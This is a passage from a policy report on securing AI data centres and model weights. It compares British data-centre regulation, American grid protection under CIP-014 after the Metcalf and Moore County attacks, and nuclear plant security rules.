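Depending on the government is also a risk for companies. The Oak Ridge bidders lost their chance because the department's priorities changed, and a tenant there could have lost its lease over a security finding. Leases at Savannah River can run for up to 50 years, or about twelve presidential terms. A company could ask for written security requirements, time to correct faults, and compensation if the government changes its plans for other reasons. It could also keep some of its computing on private land.

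The government has failed to protect its own secrets, including the records that clearances depend on. In 2015 officials disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including details of their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. A foreign intelligence service could use these details to find people to bribe or blackmail. In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to breach the NNSA, which now proposes to lease land at Savannah River for AI data centres. The Energy Department said very few systems were affected.

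Both breaches involved ordinary connected networks, and the isolated systems that hold classified data are much harder to reach. Even so, a company would be wise to give the government only what it needs. Inspectors can check how a site protects its weights without taking a copy, and an agency can tell an employer that someone has passed vetting without sending the file.

### Sharing a site with the military

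*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns about the risks of AI companies working with the national laboratories. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers. Sharing data with more partners gives hackers more places to attack, and they can pick the partner with the weakest security. The United States might also mistake an intruder who only wants commercial secrets for a spy studying nuclear weapons, and might then retaliate more harshly.

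The same confusion could arise at Savannah River, which processes tritium for nuclear warheads. A drone attack on the data centre might look like an attack on the arsenal. That could deter some attackers, as CSIS acknowledges in the case of hacking, but it will not deter those who misjudge how Washington would react. Keeping the tenant's networks, entrances and staff separate from the nuclear work would make an intruder's purpose easier to identify, though it would help less in the first minutes of an air attack.

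Some employees object to military work on principle. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. A company can accept government vetting without building weapons, but in practice a clearance needs a sponsor with classified work to offer, and most such work is for the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

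Congress could let AI companies vet staff against government records without taking on classified contracts. IFP cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent, since commercial nuclear power stations must screen their workers even though they sell only electricity. A similar rule for AI could cover people who can access the most valuable model weights.

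## Britain's regulation of data centres as critical national infrastructure

Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, a step that Washington is still debating. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was close to becoming law at the end of November 2026, would impose legal security duties on most large data centres. American companies take on government security requirements when they want federal land or classified work. The British bill sets firm deadlines for reporting incidents but no specific requirements for fences, guards or walls.

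### What the 2024 designation gave operators

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024. They were the first new sector since space and defence in 2015. In *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, the UK government promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats and coordinate the emergency services during an incident. Operators would also get priority access to security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The designation covers cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft as well as the buildings they use.

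Operators received this help with no obligations in return, and the industry welcomed it. Eighteen months later, the UK government's factsheet on the bill, *Data centres*, acknowledged that there were still no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience.

The factsheet gives the industry's concentration as one reason for regulation. Ten operators earn 80% of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its working capacity. The factsheet also cites a heatwave in July 2022, when two data centres serving a National Health Service (NHS) trust failed. Most clinical computer systems at three hospitals stopped working, and the trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology costs.

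That case also shows the limits of regulation. The two sites stopped running even though NHS trusts already had a general legal duty to manage risks under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, which the bill would extend to data centres.

### Which sites the bill covers

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as introduced, covers commercial data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, measured as the maximum electrical power available to their computing equipment. The threshold is 10 megawatts for a data centre that serves only its owner's business.

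Power is easy to measure but is an imperfect guide to a data centre's importance. If each AI chip needs 1.25 kilowatts, a company could run 7,200 chips at a private 9-megawatt site and stay below the threshold. A minister told MPs in February that the thresholds would capture the data centres whose disruption could do the most harm while sparing smaller operators, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). But a small site whose shutdown would not affect the public may still hold model weights that a foreign state would like to steal.

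The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by Baroness Kidron to cover a site of any size if an incident there would probably have a significant effect on the economy or society. The 2018 regulations already let regulators designate individual companies below a threshold on similar grounds, so the government has a way to regulate some small sites.

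The bill also applies to the government's own data centres, whereas South Korea's government held private operators to a stricter standard than itself before the Daejeon fire. The bill exempts sites run by the intelligence agencies and commercial services that handle secret or top-secret government information.

### Duties, inspections and fines

Operators would have three months to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator. They would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the computer systems their service relies on, and to limit the effects of any incident. The original bill made Ofcom and the technology department joint regulators, but the government later made Ofcom the sole regulator.

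Ofcom could demand information, interview staff and enter buildings to inspect equipment. This outside inspection improves on the self-certification in the SL5 draft. Regulators could recover their full costs from the companies they oversee, so operators would pay for both the protection and the inspections.

The bill as introduced allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the more serious breaches. A company with a turnover of £2 billion could therefore be fined up to £80 million. But if neglecting a security measure raised the chance of that fine by one percentage point, the expected cost would be only £800,000, which would not pay for much physical protection. Ofcom's power to order interim security measures may matter more than the fines.

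Singapore has chosen to license its larger sites. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence under a bill passed in October. Fines can reach S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore.

Britain's duties on data centres were not yet in force at the end of November. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill becomes law, ministers must make further regulations before the data centre rules take effect. The law firm Gowling WLG expects operators to get time to prepare, according to its *Regulating data centres*.

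### An intrusion at a 20-megawatt site

Suppose the rules are in force as introduced, and a company near London rents a 20-megawatt data centre to an AI developer. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an engineer discovers that someone has used a contractor's login to access the cooling controls. The servers are still running normally.

The operator must report the intrusion anyway, because the bill covers incidents that "could have had" a significant impact on the service.

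| Deadline | Who must be told | What the operator must tell them |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. Tuesday (24 hours) | Ofcom, with a copy to the NCSC | Its name, the service affected and brief details |
| 9 a.m. Thursday (72 hours) | Ofcom, with a copy to the NCSC | What is known about the timing, nature and likely impact, including abroad, and any incident at another regulated company that caused it |
| After the full report | Customers likely to suffer harm | Relevant details, with updates as the incident develops |

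Both deadlines start when the operator becomes aware of the incident, but an intruder may go unnoticed for months, as Sandworm did in Ukraine. An operator with poor monitoring will therefore report intrusions well after they begin without missing either deadline, although Ofcom could still penalise the poor monitoring.

The AI developer might not hear of the intrusion until Thursday. If the intruder had also reached the developer's servers, copying a one-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take just over two hours. The developer would be wise to put a much shorter deadline for reporting intrusions in its contract with the landlord.

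After receiving the report, Ofcom or the NCSC could advise the operator and warn other regulated companies, leaving out confidential information. Another site might then find the same contractor's login in its own records. The government has also proposed limits on sharing information abroad. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* lists the permitted partners as the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

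Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, wanted to remove the words "could have had", according to a UK Parliament amendment paper. Operators would then report only incidents that had caused, were causing or were likely to cause a significant impact. That would save operators work, but if an engineer locked an intruder out in time, Ofcom might never learn of the attempt. The government intends to define "significant" in later regulations, and that definition will strongly affect how many near misses operators report.

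### How the law treats physical risk

The NIS Regulations take an "all-hazards" approach. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* explains that companies must manage physical risks to the computer systems behind their service, as well as hacking. Its examples include power cuts, equipment failure, and an intruder who damages part of a system. The bill's definition of a data centre also includes the equipment for power, cooling and physical security.

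The bill treats cyber and physical risk together but leaves the choice of physical measures largely to the operator. It doesn't set a wall thickness or a response time for guards, and there is no public design basis threat for British data centres. One operator might prepare for burglars and another for drones, and both could call their measures proportionate. To assess these claims, Ofcom would need staff who understand guards and barriers as well as networks.

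The government could fill this gap later, since the bill lets ministers make regulations on physical resilience. The bill also lets them order a company to act against an imminent threat to national security. That power covers threats relating to network and information systems, so it applies more clearly to the hacking of a cooling plant than to an expected drone attack.

For now, the detailed advice on physical protection comes from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which is part of the domestic intelligence service, MI5. Its guidance, written with the NCSC, covers the perimeter, the data halls, staff, suppliers and the "meet-me rooms" where telecoms companies connect their cables. One version is for owners and another is for customers, who can use it to question a landlord before signing a lease. The guidance is voluntary, but the government could give it more force by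 including parts of it in the statutory code of practice that Ofcom's inspectors will work from.

### Security at the AI Growth Zones

The largest new sites are likely to be in AI Growth Zones, five areas where the government wants data centres built faster. The House of Commons Library briefing *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes zones capable of supporting data centres of more than 500 megawatts. Together the five could hold at least 2.5 gigawatts, more than Britain's current total of about 2 gigawatts. That would concentrate a great deal of computing in a few places, as the UAE's original plan for Stargate did.

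Developers in the zones get faster grid connections and lower energy bills. Under planning rules in England, local authorities should also give substantial weight to the national need for data centres. Faster approval makes early security advice more important, because Ofcom inspectors will have fewer options once a building is open.

The government also uses incentives to influence these decisions. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published in October, sets voluntary tests for all data centres, but "strategic" ones must meet them to qualify for extra government help. That help includes faster access to the grid, which can otherwise take years. The chance to open a site two years earlier might persuade a developer to spend more on security than the threat of a fine would.

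To meet the security test, operators should work with national technical authorities such as the NCSC, share information with the government and join exercises on prioritising essential services, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). The NPSA is also a technical authority, so this work could include advice on physical security. Participants could use the exercises to decide which services to restore first, which Daejeon's managers had not done before their fire. But the test is fairly modest, because a company could pass by cooperating with officials, without showing that its site could withstand any particular attack. The government has also not yet defined "strategic".

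### The European and Australian rules

In December 2022 the European Union adopted NIS2, which deals with cyber security, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which deals with physical threats to essential services. The latter exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties on companies, but NIS2 fills much of the gap by requiring operators to protect the physical environment of their systems as well as the systems themselves. European data centres therefore have one main set of rules for both kinds of risk, as British ones would under the UK bill, although EU member states may add physical requirements. Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation* describes the bill as a much more limited overhaul than NIS2.

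Australia's requirements for physical security are more specific than Britain's. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 and later rules, operators must have a written risk management programme that covers cyber attacks, staff, suppliers, and physical and natural hazards. They must control access to critical parts of a site and test whether their arrangements can detect, delay and respond to a breach, the three elements of the timing rule for guards and intruders. But the law covers data centres mainly because of the data they hold for the government or other critical infrastructure, so a site that only trains a private company's models could fall outside it.

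### Cost and duplication

The whole British bill would cost less than £150 million a year, according to the official impact assessment, including its rules for other businesses, such as companies that manage their customers' computer systems. The government estimates that cyber attacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year, so preventing about 1% of that damage would cover the cost. This comparison is biased in the bill's favour because it includes many losses at companies that the bill would not regulate, but it also leaves out the benefit of preventing accidental failures.

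The estimate is also too small to cover much heavy construction. Clark and colleagues mention a £10 billion data centre campus planned at Blyth in Northumberland. An extra 1% for stronger buildings there would cost £100 million, two-thirds of the annual estimate for the entire bill. If ministers later required protection against explosives or drones, operators could reasonably ask for a new assessment and for a public contribution towards defence against foreign states.

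Operators also have reason to worry about duplicate reporting. A cloud company that owns its building might answer to Ofcom for the data centre and to the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, for the cloud service. One intrusion could then require two sets of reports under the bill. If the intruder took personal data, the company might have to send the Information Commission a further report under data protection law, also within 72 hours.

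The UK government defends having twelve regulators on the grounds that different sectors face different risks. It expects common priorities to make the regulators more consistent, and clearer rules on sharing information to reduce paperwork. A single online form that sent each regulator the parts it needed would help more during an incident, when the people writing the reports may also be trying to remove the intruder.

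## How utilities and government protect the American power grid

Britain's bill would largely let data centre operators choose their own fences, guards and walls. American power companies have had similar freedom since 2015 under CIP-014, a compulsory rule on physical security. The rule applies only to their most important substations (sites where transformers raise or lower the voltage). At other sites, the companies decide how much physical protection to buy. They also share warnings, spare equipment and repair crews.

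### The attack on Metcalf

On 16 April 2013, someone cut communication cables near the Metcalf substation, south of San Jose, and then shot at its transformers from outside the fence. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) owns the substation, which helps supply Silicon Valley. The times below come from *PG&E Metcalf Incident* (2014), a set of slides from California's utility regulator, the CPUC.

| Time | Event |
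|---|---|
| 00:58 | Someone cuts one telecoms company's fibre cable |
| 01:07 | Someone cuts a second company's cable |
| 01:30 | An emergency call reports shooting |
| 01:37 | The fence alarm goes off |
| 01:45 | Protective equipment disconnects a bank of transformers |
| 01:51 | Police arrive |

The shooting damaged 13 transformers and four circuit breakers, according to CPUC. It spilled 52,000 gallons (about 197,000 litres) of oil, and restoration cost $15.4 million. Some accounts, including ASIS International's *Utility Attacks* (2014), report 17 damaged transformers, possibly because they count the breakers too.

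No customer lost power. NCRIC's *Sabotage Against Electricity and Telecommunications Targets* (2014), an assessment by a police intelligence centre in Northern California, explains that technicians elsewhere could still see the transformers' alarms despite the cut cables. They shut down the overheating equipment before the damage got worse, and other substations carried the power. It also helped that demand was very low at that hour, as Mic's *There Was a Potential Terrorist Attack in California in 2013* noted. On a hot afternoon the grid would have had less spare capacity.

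The fence gave almost no protection. Bullets passed straight through it, and its alarm went off seven minutes after the emergency call. The police took 21 minutes to arrive, and the attackers had gone by then. The first cut cable was a much earlier warning. If someone had called the police at 00:58 and they had taken the same 21 minutes, they would have arrived at 01:19, before anyone reported a shot. But the cable belonged to a telecoms company, and most cable faults have innocent causes. CPUC lists closer coordination with communications companies among the longer-term measures that followed.

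NCRIC judged that the attackers had planned ahead but were not sophisticated. Utility Dive reported that the FBI thought a disgruntled former employee was the most likely culprit. A Congressional Research Service specialist quoted by ASIS International said that grid owners had guarded mainly against vandals and copper thieves before 2014.

### How CIP-014 works

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the interstate transmission of electricity. It can order the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, to write a standard, and it can reject the result, but it cannot write one itself. Power companies and other interested parties vote on NERC's drafts, so the companies that must obey a standard also help decide what it requires.

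On 7 March 2014 FERC ordered NERC to write a physical security standard within 90 days. It approved CIP-014 that November, and the rule took effect in October 2015. Each owner of transmission substations follows the same sequence:

| Who acts | What they do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Identifies its critical substations | Every 30 months if it has any, otherwise every 60 |
| Outside expert in grid planning | Verifies the owner's assessment | 90 days |
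| Owner | Assesses threats to each critical site and writes a security plan | 120 days |
| Outside security expert | Reviews the threat assessment and the plan | 90 days |
| NERC's regional bodies | Audit the owner's compliance | At intervals |

An owner that uses all the time allowed has a reviewed plan about ten months after identifying a critical site. The plan must include a timetable for any building work, but the owner sets that timetable.

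Substations have to pass two tests before the rule requires a plan. The first is based on voltage and connections. Owners must assess every substation that operates at 500 kilovolts or more. Between 200 and 499 kilovolts, a substation must connect to at least three others and score more than 3,000 points:

score = 700 × (lines of 200–299 kV) + 1,300 × (lines of 300–499 kV)

Three 345-kilovolt lines score 3,900, which is enough. Four 230-kilovolt lines score only 2,800.

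The second test in NERC's *Reliability Standard CIP-014-2* is whether losing the substation could cause "instability, uncontrolled separation, or Cascading". Cascading means that one failure sets off others across a wide area. Only a small share of North America's tens of thousands of substations meet both tests, as FERC expected when it ordered the standard. Owners keep the names of the critical sites confidential, so customers cannot look up whether their local substation is one of them.

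The standard requires the owner to choose measures that together deter, detect, delay, assess, communicate and respond to threats, taking into account past attacks and any official warnings. It does not specify a wall height or a response time for guards. As with Britain's data centres, there is no public design basis threat to plan against. The outside reviewers make it harder to hide a poor plan, but the owner chooses them and can reject their advice if it records its reasons.

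### Moore County and the limits of the rule

On 3 December 2022, gunfire disabled two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. About 42,000 residents lost power, some for days, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Substation attacks on the rise, but NERC advises against security rules*. Ratliff, in a presentation for NERC, put the number at about 45,000.

The Metcalf substation was far more important to the national grid than those in Moore County, yet the attack on it left no customers without power because electricity could reach them by other routes. The people served by Moore County's substations had no adequate alternative supply. CIP-014 protects the grid from collapse rather than from local outages.

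Twelve days after the attack, FERC ordered NERC to review the rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Directs NERC to Present Security Report in Response to Physical Attacks* (2023) notes that attackers had also hit substations in the Pacific Northwest that November. FERC asked whether the rule covered the right sites, whether owners assessed them properly, and whether every transmission substation should have a minimum level of protection.

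NERC answered in April 2023 that it had found no evidence wider criteria would identify more critical substations, Utility Dive reported, and it advised against a minimum standard for every site. Companies reported almost 1,700 physical security incidents in 2022, 10.5% more than the year before, according to Fuller and Fitzgerald (2023). But many such incidents are vandalism or tampering, and few would threaten the wider grid.

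NERC's conclusion is reasonable if the only aim is to prevent a regional blackout. Protecting every substation would also be expensive. Work on 50,000 sites at $1 million each would cost $50 billion, and a fence and cameras might still not stop a rifle bullet. But NERC's conclusion leaves places like Moore County without a required level of protection, even though the damage to them can be serious.

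Faster recovery may be cheaper than walls for small sites. After a 2016 shooting at a substation belonging to Garkane, a rural utility in Utah, the company relied on a portable backup transformer it already had, according to E&E News' *Substation attack is new evidence of grid vulnerability*. Repairing the damaged one would cost up to $1 million. A portable unit can serve any of many substations if one is attacked, while a wall protects only one site. Regulators could require utilities to restore power within a set time and let them choose between walls and spare equipment.

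NERC agreed that owners needed to assess their substations more consistently, and a team began to revise the rule. The team's members come mostly from power companies and include an employee of Duke Energy, which owned the Moore County substations. They know how substations work, but their employers will have to pay for whatever the team decides.

The revision has been slow. NERC's *Project Update With PJM* (2025) shows that in October 2025, nearly three years after the Moore County attack, the team was preparing another draft for a vote. Companies still disagreed about how often to repeat assessments, how much lost demand should count as unacceptable, and how to treat substations close to one another. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2025) would give owners 24 months to comply, so even if the rule had been approved at the beginning of 2026, it would not have taken effect until 2028.

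FERC has been more willing to regulate small sites against hackers than against physical attack. In March 2026 it approved stronger cyber security rules for "low impact" grid systems, those whose loss would do the least damage (FERC, 2026). The difference makes some sense, because a hacker can use the same flaw at hundreds of small substations at once, while a gunman has to travel to each one.

### Sharing warnings and network data

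Much of the protection outside CIP-014 is cooperative. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) collects reports of hacking, break-ins and suspicious behaviour and sends out warnings. NERC runs it but keeps it separate from its enforcement staff, so that a company can report a weakness without risking a fine. Electricity customers ultimately fund it through fees, whereas its counterpart for the technology industry relies on its members for funding.

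Utility chief executives also meet senior federal officials through the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council. NERC told FERC in 2023 that the council had met soon after the Moore County attack, and that its leaders had then asked the E-ISAC and trade associations to write a security guide for sites outside CIP-014. The guide is voluntary and gives utilities no money for equipment such as cameras.

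Some utilities go further and share network data through the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program. Sensors at the edge of each company's network send traffic data to analysts at a national laboratory, who compare it with classified intelligence. If they find a match, they can warn the utility without revealing how the government knew what to look for. The utilities and the government each contribute information that the other cannot easily get.

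Small utilities are harder to protect this way because they may have nobody free to study the warnings. Chinese hackers spent 300 days inside the network of a small public utility in Massachusetts (Kovacs, 2025, *Over 370 Organizations Take Part in GridEx VIII Grid Security Exercise*). Sharing also depends on legal protection. In November 2026, electric utilities joined other industries in urging Congress to renew the 2015 information-sharing law before it expired (Geller, 2026, *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

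### Sharing transformers and repair crews

Large transformers take a long time to replace, but few utilities want to keep a spare for every one they own. Sharing a pool of spares costs less. In a hypothetical group of 20 utilities, each has a 5% chance a year of losing a transformer, independently of the others. Four shared spares would be enough in about 99.7% of years, so the group could buy four spares instead of 20.

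The saving depends on transformers failing independently. A storm or an attacker can destroy several in one night. The Metcalf attack damaged 13, although PG&E repaired the site within about four weeks. A spare must also match the voltage and fit the site, and it can weigh hundreds of tonnes, which makes it hard to move.

The terms of a pool of spare transformers matter as much as its size. The industry's Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which dates from 2006, obliges members to sell spares to a member that needs them, but only after a terrorist attack that leads the president to declare an emergency. The Metcalf attack would not have qualified, because the FBI did not consider it terrorism. Grid Assurance, a company founded by several utilities, instead stores spare equipment for its subscribers.

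**Mutual aid** works similarly for people. After a hurricane, utilities hundreds of miles away send line crews and trucks, and the company they help reimburses them. Utilities have a similar arrangement for cyber specialists. They practise mutual aid every storm season, so managers already know whom to call and how to settle the bill. An attack on several regions at once would strain the system much more, because each utility might want to keep its crews at home.

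### The GridEx VIII exercise

Every two years the E-ISAC runs GridEx, the largest grid security exercise in North America. GridEx VIII took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, and executives and officials met the next day for a separate discussion exercise. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). They included gas, water and telecoms companies as well as utilities.

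The GridEx VIII exercise simulated a coordinated cyber and physical attack by a foreign state. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) mentions a sporting event, drones and military threats. In one part of the exercise, drones attacked a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear power station. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NERC*, this caused extensive load shedding, meaning that operators had to cut off customers to keep the rest of the grid stable.

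NERC published its findings on 2 March 2026, two days after the start of the war in which Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres. Participants found federal advice on drones scattered and inconsistent, and were unsure which detection equipment they could lawfully use. A NERC spokeswoman told Utility Dive that utilities cannot act against a drone until it has landed, when it has often already done its damage. NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to say which technology is lawful and what help they would provide in an attack.

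The December 2025 law that lets trained local police disable drones could help protect substations near a police force with the right equipment. The Federal Aviation Administration has also proposed letting certain sites request limits on nearby drone flights (Swisher, 2026, *Drones are the next big security challenge for critical infrastructure*). These limits would not stop an attacker, but guards could recognise a hostile drone sooner if there were fewer innocent ones nearby.

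The exercise also exposed gaps in communication. Threat Beat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* lists two further recommendations. Military bases and utilities should agree on how much power the bases need, and the engineers who coordinate the grid should have better contact with the chief executives' council in a large emergency. Executives need to know which lines the engineers can restore first to set sensible priorities.

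### Whether the grid is safer

The growth in participation is little evidence of how well utilities would withstand an attack. Attendance had fallen at the previous two exercises, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx*, and 370 is still well below the 526 organisations that took part in 2019. The organisers had also made it easier to join. *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025) describes a scaled-down version for small utilities and a slide deck for those that only want a discussion. Companies can also use the exercise to meet compulsory testing requirements, which gives them a good reason to attend regardless of what they learn.

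The American Public Power Association reports that the industry acted on recommendations from the 2023 exercise. Its two examples, greater participation by Canadian partners and easier access for smaller organisations, are both changes to the exercise itself. A count of the weaknesses found in 2023 that companies had fixed by 2025 would be more useful.

Incident counts are also hard to interpret. After Metcalf, NCRIC received many more reports of suspicious activity around power and telecoms sites, but attributed the rise to greater vigilance rather than more attacks. The 10.5% increase in 2022 could partly reflect the same effect. Counts can rise because a reporting campaign succeeds, or fall because a utility stops watching its substations, even if the threat to the grid hasn't changed.

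Even spending on security is weak evidence that a site is secure. PG&E posted guards at Metcalf after the shooting and planned about $100 million of security work across its substations. In August 2014, thieves still cut through the fence there and took construction tools. The theft tested whether the guards responded to the alarms they already had, but it was not a fair test of the final design because the upgrades were unfinished.

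Regulators could learn more from unannounced tests. An inspector might trigger a fence alarm and time the response, or ask a utility to show that its spare transformer fits a named site and can get there by road. Because serious attacks are rare, these tests would give results much sooner than outage records. Regulators could also compare how long customers wait for power after attacks on utilities with and without portable transformers.

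### What could work for AI data centres

CIP-014's procedure would suit AI data centres fairly well. Congress could give a regulator the power to order a standard, let industry specialists draft it by a deadline, and require outsiders to check each company's work. The SL5 Task Force has already brought together many of the people who could write such a standard, but no regulator can make companies follow it. A data centre version would need a different definition of "critical", since a stolen model can do great harm without interrupting any service.

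Utilities can pay for protection more easily than AI developers can. A utility can ask its regulators to let it recover reasonable security costs through electricity prices, and its customers usually cannot switch to a competitor. PG&E's $100 million, spread over roughly five million electricity accounts, comes to about $20 each. An AI developer that raises its prices to pay for guards may lose customers to one that does not. This is a strong argument for applying a security standard to all developers at once.

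Under cost recovery, utilities usually earn a return on what they build but are only reimbursed for wages. If the allowed return is 10%, a utility earns about $1 million of profit in the first year on a $10 million wall, but none on $10 million spent on guards. It may therefore prefer walls even where guards would work better, and regulators have to check that the work is worth the money. AI developers have a better incentive to keep costs down, but they may spend too little.

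Competition also makes sharing harder for cloud companies than for utilities. A cloud company that lends chips may help a rival train a better model, whereas a utility loses no customers by lending a transformer. Generators, pumps and cooling units are more promising for a shared pool because lending them gives rivals no advantage in AI. Rivals may cooperate in an emergency, as Yandex's competitors did after the drone strikes, but an operator would be unwise to count on this without a contract.

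Network sensors would be useful mainly at a data centre's boundary, since they would miss most of the traffic between chips. Operators would also have to convince customers that analysts were not reading their data.

### The substations that feed data centres

Many large data centres draw their power from 230-kilovolt substations. A substation with two lines at that voltage scores 1,400 points under CIP-014, less than half the threshold for coverage, so its owner does not have to assess it. A data centre operator could spend heavily on its own perimeter and still lose outside power in an attack on a substation with an ordinary wire fence.

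The grid also depends on data centres. In July 2024 a fault on a line in Northern Virginia led data centres using about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. Engineers then had to manage a sudden surplus of electricity, which can also destabilise a grid. A 2025 NERC report lists large users such as these among the main risks, according to the American Public Power Association. If the revised CIP-014 counts lost demand, it might extend to some substations that serve clusters of data centres.

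Google wants cloud companies and utilities to work more closely on security. In *Securing data centers, together*, Smith and D'Souza (2026) write that Google depends on a reliable grid, and they propose to supply utilities with AI tools and cyber defences. The proposal also advertises Google's products. Smith and D'Souza ask energy companies to add capacity and improve their resilience, but do not offer to help pay for walls or spare transformers.

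A large data centre could easily afford to contribute. Spending an extra $5 million on the substation that supplies a $30 billion campus would add less than 0.02% to the cost of the campus. State regulators could let the utility charge the data centre directly, so that households would not pay to protect a private company's supply. The money would do the most good where the substation also serves a town.

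Backup generators give an operator time, but in a long outage the operator still depends heavily on fuel deliveries. At about 270 litres of diesel per megawatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site would burn roughly 2.6 million litres in four days, or 72 tanker loads of 36,000 litres each. If the outage covered the whole region, hospitals and water companies would be looking for fuel too.

An operator may not be able to find out whether its substation is on the confidential list, but it should ask its utility whether its two power feeds come from separate substations, how far apart those are, and whether a suitable spare transformer exists. It should also ask when the utility would disconnect and reconnect it if load shedding became necessary. Texas already requires new large users to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. A data centre that runs software for a hospital should inform the utility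 before an emergency, because engineers cannot tell from a power meter what the computers are doing.

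## How nuclear plants and government divide the defence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, writes an official design basis threat, which describes the attackers that each nuclear plant's owner must be able to defeat. The grid and data centres have no official equivalent. The owner pays for the plant's guards and barriers, and the government is responsible for stopping any stronger attack. The NRC tests the defences by staging mock attacks, but it plans to leave these to the owners after 2028.

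### The threat on paper

The design basis threat has been in federal regulations since 1979, and the NRC revises it when the danger changes. It covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, according to the Government Accountability Office report *Nuclear Power Plants*. The NRC publishes only a general version because an attacker who knew the exact figures could bring a larger team.

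In 2003, the NRC toughened the threat that plants must defend against, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Congressional Research Service (2006) summarised the public features of a further revision. Under that revision, the attackers may come in several teams from several directions, by land or water, and an insider may help them. They know what to hit, are willing to die, and may combine a vehicle bomb with another assault.

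Owners build their defensive strategies and security plans around this description, as the NRC (2007) explained when it put the revised threat into its rules. An owner that knows how many attackers to plan for can work out how many guards it needs, but Russia's data centre operators have no such description to work from.

### Enemies of the United States

The NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), excuses owners from designing a plant to withstand attack by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The rule dates from a time when people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

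A power company cannot run an air force, so it makes sense to leave defence against bombers and missiles to the state. But the rule does not require the armed forces to have defences ready at any particular plant.

The wording also doesn't settle who counts as an enemy. A terrorist could be an "other person" hostile to the United States, yet the NRC requires plants to defend against terrorists. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) describes the design basis threat as focused on attackers who do not work for a state. In practice, a plant has to prepare for a certain number of attackers with certain weapons and skills, because its guards cannot tell who sent them.

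It is harder to decide who should defend against state-backed hackers. They may log in with a stolen password, as a criminal would, and the plant's staff have to block the login long before anyone knows who was behind it. Mandiant did not publicly link the October 2022 blackout in Ukraine to Russian military intelligence until the following year. A state can also spend years preparing an attack that no power company could be expected to stop. The owner's duty ends somewhere between blocking a stolen password and stopping an attack like that, but the government cannot easily take over at that point because it does not run the plant's network.

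Drones raise a similar problem, since a hobbyist and an army can fly the same model. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) writes that the NRC has never required plants to defend themselves against attack by jets or drones. Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, has criticised the agency's security rules for decades. He recounts that al-Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York in 2001 but decided against it, partly because its planners wrongly believed the airspace was protected.

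Nuclear plant owners have to limit the damage from an air attack. Since 2009 they have needed procedures for specific aircraft threats and plans for fighting the resulting fires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). A similar division of responsibility would have suited Amazon's sites in the Gulf, where the company could not shoot down a drone but could have prepared for the fire.

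### From the outer land to the reactor

A nuclear plant is divided into areas, each harder to enter than the one around it. The outermost is the land the owner controls, where guards may search vehicles. The next is the protected area, which has barriers and alarms around it. The innermost are the vital areas, which contain equipment that attackers would need to disable to cause a serious release of radiation.

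The NRC's rules have long specified many details, including clear ground beside the barriers, a minimum level of lighting and at least ten armed responders. These responders must stop attackers without waiting for the police. The owner therefore controls both parts of the timing rule, the delay and the response.

Guards decide what to protect by working out "target sets". A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor's core or uncover its spent fuel. In a simplified example, a reactor can be cooled by either of two pumps or by a valve that operators open by hand. Attackers would have to stop all three, so the guards succeed if they save any one of them. A data centre operator could use the same method to find which combination of chillers, pumps and power feeds would, if lost, shut down a hall.

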